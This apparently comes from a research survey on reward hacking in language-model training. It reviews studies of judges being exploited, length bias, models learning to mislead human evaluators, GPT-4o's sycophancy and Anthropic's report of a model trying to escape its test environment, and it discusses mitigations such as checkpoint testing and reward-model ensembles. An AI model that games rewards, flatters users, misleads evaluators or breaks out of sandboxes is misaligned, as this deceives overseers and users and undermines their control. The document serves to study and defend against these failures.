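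The simulator's average error of 11.3% slightly overstates its accuracy, because it includes a recipe with a lower learning rate for which both the simulator and the five real runs had zero error. The researchers record the last step as the onset when a run never reaches onset, so probably neither the real nor the simulated runs typically reached it under that recipe. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five real runs. The simulator was also hardly better than five real runs at predicting early onset, the step by which a fifth of runs had reached onset. And because it learns from runs in which exploits have already appeared, it can't predict the use of a loophole that no model has yet found.

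Deng and colleagues also simulated various orderings of the same problems and chose four of their own designs that looked promising. In real training, with the loophole still open, these reached onset 96.6% later on average than four simpler orderings, which nearly doubled the useful phase. The model also solved slightly more problems honestly before onset. The simulator's contribution is less clear, because they report no real runs for designs that it ranked low.

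### Which of a judge's flaws comes first

A language model used as a judge can accept answers that contain no work, such as a bare claim to be correct. A judge may have several such flaws. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward, and tracked 14 known patterns of empty answer.

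The experiment used seven judges, the largest with 35 billion parameters, and two pools of problems. Before training, the policy succeeded in 17% of its attempts on the hard pool and 76% on the easy one. Four judges graded runs on both pools, and the other three graded runs only on the hard pool. Each pairing of judge and pool had three runs with different random seeds, which made 33 runs, and three control runs brought the total to 36.

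On its own, the policy produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers mixed them into a fine-tuning stage before the 33 runs. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares between seeds. Together the patterns replaced about a quarter of the examples, far more than an ordinary dataset would contain by accident.

They then predicted the first exploit from what they call exposure, the number of rewarded answers that a pattern should bring in per training step:

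$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times (\text{share of answers with the pattern}) \times (\text{share of those the judge accepts})$$

where 256 is the number of answers per step. A pattern that makes up 4% of answers and fools the judge half the time has an exposure of 5.1. One that makes up 1% and fools it 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the first should take hold sooner even though the judge is better at catching it.

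Exploits took hold in 12 of the 33 runs. An exploit counted as taking hold after a rise of five percentage points in two successive evaluations, a much earlier threshold than the one-half mark that Deng and colleagues use. In all 12 runs, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was first in six of those runs, and the policy's most common pattern was first in two. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The pattern with the higher exposure again took hold first in every run.

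Higher overall accuracy did not protect a judge from being exploited. Fine-tuning one judge raised its grading accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but the fine-tuned version accepted the empty patterns more often. As a result, policies trained on the hard pool exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three seeds and the original judge in only one.

Doubling exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before a pattern took hold, by which time the pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. In the three control runs, which had no planted patterns, nothing took hold within 300 steps. But the policy naturally gave empty answers so rarely that even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded only about eight in that time. The controls therefore don't show that training against the judge for longer would have been safe, and they are compatible with Prime Intellect's view that rare exploits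 are slow to take hold.

Exposure does little to predict what happens after the first exploit. In several runs, the first exploit later gave way to a pattern that the judge accepted more often. Once most answers to a prompt use the same exploit, their average score is roughly that exploit's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often has a positive advantage.

### Biases that go with good answers

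Judges also have milder biases, such as scoring answers higher for certain words or a confident tone. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such biases one at a time by adding a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a particular feature. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on instruction-following and on health questions, with four biases for each. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478, where onset is the point at which both the unearned reward and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had passed set thresholds.

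The timing depended largely on whether good answers already tended to have the feature. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones. The two latest onsets, at steps 460 and 478, were for answers that praised themselves, with odds ratios of 0.57 and 0.53. The three earliest, at steps 68, 91 and 116, had odds ratios of 1.02, 0.91 and 1.09. We would expect this pattern from leakage in Moya and colleagues' analysis, where learning to give right answers also makes exploits more likely. Six runs are too few to say much about the exact relation, and the order of the three earliest onsets doesn't follow the odds ratio.

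The researchers suspect that in the two runs without exploitation, the feature was too rare in that kind of answer for the model to find in the time available.

Most of the exploits spread quickly after onset, which also fits the analysis, because each exploit the grader accepts adds to the gradient that favours exploits. The exception was a strict layout, whose share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. The model managed this layout only 66% of the time even when the prompt asked for it. A larger bonus made onset earlier but didn't speed up the rise, so the model seems to have been limited by its ability to produce the layout.

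### Harder problems, earlier exploits

All 12 of the runs in which Lyu and colleagues saw exploits take hold used the hard pool. GRPO's way of scoring answers explains why the easy pool was safer. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the policy's answers to a prompt and a share $f$ of the answers that use an exploit, the exploit's average advantage is about

$$\frac{f - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. An exploit that fools the judge half the time therefore has an average advantage of +0.75 on hard problems and −0.29 on easy ones, so training on hard problems strengthens the exploit and training on easy ones weakens it. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

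Exploits were also more common and began sooner on harder problems in coding runs. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on sets of programming problems that it could initially solve 20%, 38% or 49% of the time. With no countermeasures, the model came to exploit the tests in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest, where exploitation began about 70 steps later on average. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five already-trained models in text games and found that most exploited more often as the tasks got harder.

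Prime Intellect's results suggest that problems can also be too easy. In a second set of experiments, the 1-billion-parameter model wrote short texts that had to meet several explicit requirements, and a hidden reward again favoured one word.

| Score for the stated task | Steps until half the texts had the word |
|---|---|
| stuck near zero, because only meeting every requirement counted | 38 |
| full marks from the start, with only the easiest requirement | 47 |
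| full marks from the start, with any one requirement enough | 51 |
| rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread most slowly when the model could still improve at the stated task. When every text gets the same task score, only the presence of the word determines which texts score above average. In the same report, forbidding a letter that the rewarded word contained made the word spread more, apparently because the new rule made it harder to score well on the task. Khalifa and colleagues observed that exploits became common as honest progress levelled off, which fits this account.

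Very easy problems are safer under a pass/fail grader because an exploit can't outscore a right answer. But the hidden word earned a bonus on top of the task score, so even a perfect text could score higher by including it. Easier problems should therefore protect a model better against exploits that replace honest work than against exploits that are added to it.

### Why starting with easy problems can backfire

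In the SimHack runs, exploitation began earlier when problems were ordered from easy to hard than under many other orderings. Wong and colleagues used the same 4-billion-parameter model and much the same loophole, but their seemingly contradictory result came from replacing hard problems with easier ones. An easy-first order keeps every hard problem and puts them last.

Suppose the model solves half the problems 60% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. In a random order, about 35% of the answers in each batch are right. In an easy-first order, 60% are right in the first half of training and 10% in the second, if we ignore what the model learns along the way. An exploit on a given hard problem earns the same advantage in either order. But in a mixed batch, successes on the easier problems also push the shared weights towards honest work, and that push is mostly missing late in an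 easy-first run.

Deng and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it. Practice on the easy problems should also make the later ones easier, which would counteract this effect, but evidently not by enough in their runs.

Sampling more answers per prompt also made the onset earlier. If one answer in 1,000 is an exploit, going from 256 answers per step to 1,024 raises the chance of sampling at least one exploit from 23% to 64%. But the larger step uses four times as many answers, so reaching the onset in fewer steps may not take fewer answers or less compute.

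### What Anthropic reports from its own training

Published experiments usually leave one known loophole open. Production training uses many environments, each with its own tasks and grader, and nobody knows all their loopholes in advance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and exploits and misconfigurations began to outpace its ability to filter or fix them.

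In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to a reviewer in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive caveats to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from a checkpoint that predated this behaviour. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company noticed only late in training that the model tended to exploit its graders.

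In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included broken tasks and misconfiguration as well as exploits. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

To see what this screening prevents, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems to complete its task. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't do this to the same degree. Training past the onset may therefore cause much more harm than poor answers to the training problems.

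Anthropic doesn't publish exploit rates by training step, so outsiders can't compare when exploitation begins in its models with when it begins in the small experiments. In a later assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says that reducing exploits in reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance. A more capable model should solve more problems honestly, which the evidence above suggests would delay exploitation. But it can also find loopholes that a weaker model would miss, and developers tend to give it harder problems.

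## Does an early gain show that the reward measures the right thing?

An early gain doesn't show that the reward measures the right thing, even though a reward that correlates with the goal should produce one. It shows that training changed something that raises the measured score, but the model may only be writing longer answers, making its mistakes more convincing, or using an ability it already had. To find out, researchers need a control, meaning a second run or measurement that would come out differently if the gain were only apparent.

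### How much of the gain was length

Preference training usually makes answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. Those in WebGPT came from human judges, those in Stack from votes on technical answers at Stack Exchange, and those in RLCD from a language model prompted to write both good and bad replies.

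The researchers sorted the answers from before and after training by length, into bins 20 tokens wide, and measured how much the reward rose in each bin. The weighted average of these rises is the part of the gain that length can't explain.

| Data | Average length before and after (tokens) | Correlation between reward and length | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.72 | 2% |
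| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.67 | 27% |

Stack's share may be high because its answers were already close to the length limit before training, so there was little to gain from writing more. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers written before training were as long as those written after it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the average length to 120 tokens, other features still accounted for only 15% of the gain.

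The idealised formula from the covariance argument gives a benchmark for these shares. For a small push, the proxy reward rises at a rate equal to its variance, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{length}]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid \text{length})\big]$$

The first part is the gain from moving to lengths that score well, and the second is the gain from better-scoring answers of the same length. If score and length are roughly linearly related, length's share of the gain should equal the square of their correlation, which gives 52% for WebGPT, 30% for Stack and 45% for RLCD. The measured shares were 98%, 47% and 73%, so length accounted for more of the gain than predicted in all three cases.

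Training probably favours surface features such as length partly because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Learning to write more raises the score on almost every prompt, whereas learning a correct fact about tax law helps only on questions about tax law. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that training favours surface features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

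### A reward for nothing but length

A gain from length can still be real, since a longer answer may be more informative, at least until it is longer than readers want. Singhal and colleagues therefore trained models on a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compared the trained models' answers with the starting policy's on 500 prompts per dataset.

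| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

*Share of comparisons won against the starting policy.*

The length reward did about as well as the reward models. A developer who saw only the 58% for WebGPT would have had no reason to think the reward model had taught the policy anything except to write more.

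But length alone doesn't explain the win rates. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer on average than the answers from length training, but it won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive padding would probably take the policy far from its starting point, so a policy that the penalty keeps close may have to add description instead. If so, the answers improved even though the reward measured only length.

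The simulated annotators may have their own bias towards length, as the researchers warn, and no people judged these answers. On WebGPT, though, much of the added length made little difference even to the simulated annotators' judgments. When the researchers rescaled the rewards during training, answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230 and still won 49% of comparisons against those from standard PPO. The same change reduced quality somewhat on the other two datasets, where the shorter answers won 46% and 41%.

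Singhal and colleagues traced the bias mainly to the reward models. They balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers were no more likely to win, and the reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. Its accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is hardly better than guessing. Another fix halved the correlation without lowering accuracy, so a reward model for this data doesn't have to depend as heavily on length.

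The length-only run is the control. If training on a reward model does no better, the gain is no evidence that the reward model measures anything about quality besides length. Comparing answers of equal length is an easier check, but it leaves out any real benefit of saying more.

### When approval rose and correctness didn't

Human judges might seem the obvious way to settle whether an answer is better, and many experiments use a gold reward only as a stand-in for them. But people can also mistake a convincing answer for a correct one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks with known answers, so they could score the judges as well as the model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

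In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes and access to the passage. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote Python programs. The 10 evaluators had ten minutes and could run each program on their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

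They trained the reading model with PPO against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. They used two tests because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

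| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained. On the trained model's programs, they spent slightly longer, 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

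On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program the model wrote before this training failed the evaluator's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests.

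A developer who chose the programming reward by its agreement with human judgement would have picked the two simple tests over the full suite, a more accurate measure that averages 34 tests per problem. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, while real correctness had a correlation of only 0.49.

As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness. Correctness then improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators approved far fewer additional wrong answers than after ordinary training. PPO could therefore improve the models at these tasks, and whether it did depended largely on the reward.

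### Could the model have been right?

The reading experiment has a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens before showing it to the policy. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the questions. The reward model never saw the passage. Wen told them that this followed earlier work, where human judges hadn't seen the whole passage either. But Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in that work had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

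Honest attempts were therefore unlikely to do better than guessing, and the reward model's scores could reflect only whether an argument sounded plausible. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 8B and had the policy reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the proxy reward rose too. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the passages again. The policy learned little beyond guessing, but accuracy no longer fell as the proxy reward rose, so by their definition it wasn't exploiting the reward. The original paper's main result, that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same, wouldn't count as exploitation under that definition either. Testing for that result would have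 required a new human study, which they didn't run.

They also reran only the version with the general reward model. The programming task had milder faults of the same kind. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write them densely.

So the reading result is weak evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that a policy learns to look right instead of being right when looking right is the easier way to earn reward. When most of the passage was missing, making a better argument was almost the only way to earn more reward, but once the passage was restored, correct answers earned more reward and the policy learned to give them.

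In this case, a developer can use an answer key to tell real gains from apparent ones. Before training, the developer should also check whether a capable reader could find the right answer from the same input the policy gets, and whether the grader has enough information to recognise it.

### Gains from a coin flip

An answer key can show that a model improved on a test, but not that the reward caused the improvement. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, on rewards that ranged from correct to meaningless. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of problems.

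| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Most of these gains appeared within the first 50 steps. The researchers also varied the coin flip to reward 0.1%, 30% or 70% of answers at random, and the gains were similar but took different amounts of time to appear. Rewarding no answers left the model unchanged because every advantage was then zero.

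Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed about the same or got worse with random or wrong rewards, and the OLMo models improved significantly only when the reward was correct. Within the Qwen family, smaller models benefited less from random rewards. Shao and colleagues therefore attribute Qwen's gains to behaviour the models had learned in pretraining, which reinforcement learning made more common.

The result for wrong answers seems to contradict the sign rule for pass/fail graders, which predicts that accuracy should have fallen. The rule doesn't account for habits that carry over between problems, and these might improve a model's work even when the model learned them from wrong answers.

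### Why a meaningless reward could help

Shao and colleagues found one such habit, which they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often works through a problem by writing Python, although it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, even with the spurious rewards. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without.

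A shift towards code also can't be the whole explanation. Weighting the accuracies of answers with and without code by their shares gives the starting score, 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4. If the model had used code in every answer, and code answers had stayed as accurate as before, the score would have risen by 11.5 points to 60.9. With the coin-flip reward it rose by 21.4 points, so something else must have made the answers more accurate, such as fewer formatting mistakes or more consistent choices of tokens.

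A coin flip has zero covariance with everything, so under the idealised argument it shouldn't change the model in any consistent direction. The first version of the paper left the mechanism unresolved, but in the February 2026 version Shao and colleagues trace it to clipping, the rule in GRPO that stops updates on a token once its probability has moved far enough. With a typical limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.012 or fall to 0.008 before updates stop. A token that starts at 0.9 can fall to 0.72, but its upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push up as often as down. Because clipping removes only the downward pushes on the likely token, training on balance makes that token more likely.

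One way to test this explanation is to take only one gradient step per batch. The model's probabilities then haven't changed since it wrote the answers, so clipping never applies, and rewarding answers by coin flip should bring no systematic gain.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the effect of clipping under random rewards as mainly a change in entropy. That fits the earlier finding that training a model to be more certain, with no reward, improved its scores.

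### Reasoning or memory?

A model could also have memorised answers during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that results like these are unreliable because of data contamination, meaning that the model has already seen the test problems. It tests coin-flip rewards, rewards for any wrong answer and rewards for the model's own most common wrong answers. If contamination explains the gains, training on a meaningless reward has made the model better at recalling solutions, and the improvement won't carry over to new problems.

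Shao and colleagues' own data partly support this critique. On AIME 2024, a harder maths competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with the correct reward and 10.2 with either the coin flip or the wrong answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the model's knowledge cutoff, the correct reward had a clear advantage and the others changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. However, each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

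Later work hasn't settled the dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This addresses contamination in the training problems, but the model could still have memorised the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the model that it links to a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. However, it counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include questions the model had learned to solve, so this method can't show how much of the gain came from memorisation.

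Another objection is that the starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official figures and standardised evaluations. They argue that before anyone claims training has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained one prompted with a few worked examples. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt and that even an irrelevant prompt can sometimes give it a high starting score. Some of the early gain may therefore have been available through prompting alone.

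All these explanations attribute the gain to pretraining, but they disagree about whether the model became better at maths, which only tests on new problems can show. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers can train the same model with rewards assigned by coin flip and compare the gains. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a new reward that adds 20 points has done no better than the coin-flip reward, and even the correct reward beat the coin flip by only 7.7 points. Repeating the experiment on another model family reduces the risk of crediting the reward for behaviour specific to one family, and a well-chosen prompt for the untrained model gives a fairer starting score.

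### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what had changed and how the update passed its tests.

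One of OpenAI's changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Others involved memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

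Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below a candid one on the primary signal, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points in its favour. With any one or two of the changes, the candid answer still scores higher. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training starts to reinforce it. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

Before the release, the automatic evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results from users.

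The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on much the same evidence. The trial tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up by agreeing with users would probably do well. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A rating given straight after an answer can't show whether the advice later turned out to be bad.

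OpenAI published no reward curves, so outsiders can't tell whether the model improved before it became sycophantic or got worse from the start. It also didn't report a run without the new reward signal, which would have shown how much the ratings contributed. To separate better answers from more agreeable ones, OpenAI could have asked the model the same question while posing as users with opposite opinions, and counted how often the answer changed to suit the user. Judges who weren't being flattered could then have rated the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

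## How can engineers find the stopping point or move it?

Engineers can find the stopping point by using a small number of trusted scores to test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different steps of training. To move the stopping point, they need a better proxy. The largest measured improvement came from retraining the grader on expert feedback as the policy changed. Ensembles of reward models also help, but they miss errors that all their members share. KL penalties mostly determine where a run ends.

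### Testing checkpoints

The simplest remedy is to have a trusted grader score a sample of the policy's answers at regular intervals, stop training when that score falls, and keep the previous checkpoint. Ye and Benton did this every 50 to 100 steps when they trained on a grader that never changed. In the runs where they refreshed a prompted grader, the expert scored 100 answers every 50 steps. The story-writing policy produced 64 answers per step, or 3,200 between checks, so the checks needed about 3% as many expert scores as grading every training answer.

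A hundred answers per checkpoint are too few to detect small changes in the average score. If story scores at one checkpoint have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 100 has a standard error of 1 point, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.4. A fall of 3 points would be distinguishable from noise, but a fall of 1 point wouldn't. Detecting a 1-point fall at two standard errors would take about 800 answers per checkpoint. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints should lower that number, because differences between prompts cancel.

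When engineers pick the highest-scoring of many checkpoints, its score also tends to be too high. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each average has a standard error of 1 point, the highest will look about 1.5 points better than it is. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh answers removes this bias.

Missing the peak slightly costs little, because the curve is flat at the top. *Critical-State RL* (2026) illustrates this with a toy model in which the proxy reward is $1 - e^{-\theta}$ and the true reward is

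$$J(\theta) = 1 - e^{-\theta} - c\,\theta$$

where θ grows with training and c sets the cost of each further unit. The true reward peaks at $\theta = -\log c$. With c = 0.15, the peak value is 0.565, at about step 10, and the reward falls to 0.449 by step 60. The simulation used a stopping rule with some patience for noisy scores. When the rule followed the true reward, it stopped at step 9.2 on average, with a reward of 0.560. When it followed the proxy, it stopped at step 19, with a reward of 0.547.

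The proxy reward was a good enough guide here only because it leveled off soon after the true reward peaked. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy reward kept climbing, so stopping only when it leveled off would have been far too late.

One run's stopping point is also a poor guide to the next run's. In the toy model, raising c from 0.08 to 0.45 moves the peak from step 22 to step 2. Ye and Benton's peaks varied even when only the random seed changed, so each run needs its own checks. A policy can also collapse between two checks and lose far more than the toy model suggests, which is a reason to save checkpoints often, even if the expert scores only some of them.

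The angle-based rule from Karwowski and colleagues needs no trusted scores during training, but it often stops much too early.

### Why a KL penalty may only end the run sooner

If training finds the exact optimum, a KL penalty of strength λ gives the exponential formula with t = 1/λ, so each λ gives a point on the same curve. In the three-answer example, the goal peaks at about λ = 0.36, and a weaker penalty takes the policy past that peak. Choosing λ therefore means choosing where to stop, and a developer needs trusted scores to choose well. Tying the KL budget to the amount of preference data, as Aouad and colleagues suggest, gives only a rough starting value.

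Gao and colleagues' measurements fit this account, since their penalised runs gained no more gold reward than runs stopped early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts that result but points out that the penalised policies earned more proxy reward than the early-stopped ones at the same KL divergence. The two sets of policies must therefore have been different, and they might behave differently on new prompts even though their gold rewards matched.

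A penalty could, in principle, do better than early stopping. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) observe in *Helping or Herding?* that the policy a run reaches at a given KL divergence from its starting point isn't necessarily the best one at that distance. Longer training with a suitable penalty might find a better policy equally close to the start. For this reason, they trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each penalty strength λ, but their experiments compare reward models and don't test whether a penalty beats early stopping.

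Penalties strong enough to prevent over-optimisation can also hurt performance. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation with a single reward model, which made the policy perform significantly worse. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), a penalty above a certain strength dominated the later stages of training and held back further gains in reward. A coefficient of 0.5 could make training collapse. These coefficients depend on the scale of the reward, so they don't transfer between training setups.

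A penalty on the policy's distance from its starting point penalizes good changes as much as bad ones. Eisenstein and colleagues note that developers want the policy to move away from that point wherever they can be confident of an improvement.

### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which affects the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores in three ways. The invented numbers below show how the choice of method matters.

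| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mean favours the first exploit over the honest answer, while the two cautious rules reject it. No rule rejects the second.

The experiment used open models and followed Gao and colleagues' design. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, each proxy in the main comparison had 44 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold reward. In one version, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

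With best-of-n, neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation up to n = 12,500, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat single reward models, ending with a gold reward up to about 30% higher with clean labels and 75% higher with noisy ones. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model had needed a penalty 20 times as large.

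The disagreement between the five reward models supports the explanation. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean score, but by only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently finding answers that some of the models scored too highly.

The gains of 30% and 75% probably overstate the benefit, because they come from comparing gold rewards after a fixed amount of optimisation. By then, a policy trained on a single reward model may be well past its peak, and a developer who tested checkpoints and kept the best one would have recovered part of the difference with much less effort.

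Four or five members were enough in these experiments, but an ensemble that size still requires training several reward models and scoring every answer with each. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a version that needs less computation, with three scoring layers on one shared network. It reached about the same gold reward as three separate models, with one pass over the training data instead of three. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), another comparison found that ensembles were harder to exploit when each member had its own small set of weights (LoRA adapters) inside the shared network than when the members differed only in their last layer.

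### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained five versions of T5, an open Google model, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they fine-tuned every version into a reward model five times, which gave them 25 reward models per size. They could then compare ensembles built from one pretrained model to ensembles built from different ones.

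The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons but gave different scores to the answers that optimisation selected. Two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest score to different answers out of the same 16 more than half the time. Reward models built from the same pretrained model as the one selecting answers also overrated the selected answers, so they were a poor check on it.

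In a best-of-n test on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model judged the summaries chosen by smaller ones. Those chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy's in 85.3% of comparisons. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models that shared the same pretraining, and to 90% with five that were pretrained separately. Under reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores fell most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. However, pretraining five models takes far more compute than fine-tuning one model five times, and ensembles that save compute by sharing a network lose the variety that separate pretraining provides.

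Even the most varied ensembles failed when their members had learned the same bias. In a helpful dialogue task, roughly 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, but after reinforcement learning with the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the original post. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The policy was producing answers so unlike the training data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction, so disagreement between them did not reveal the error.

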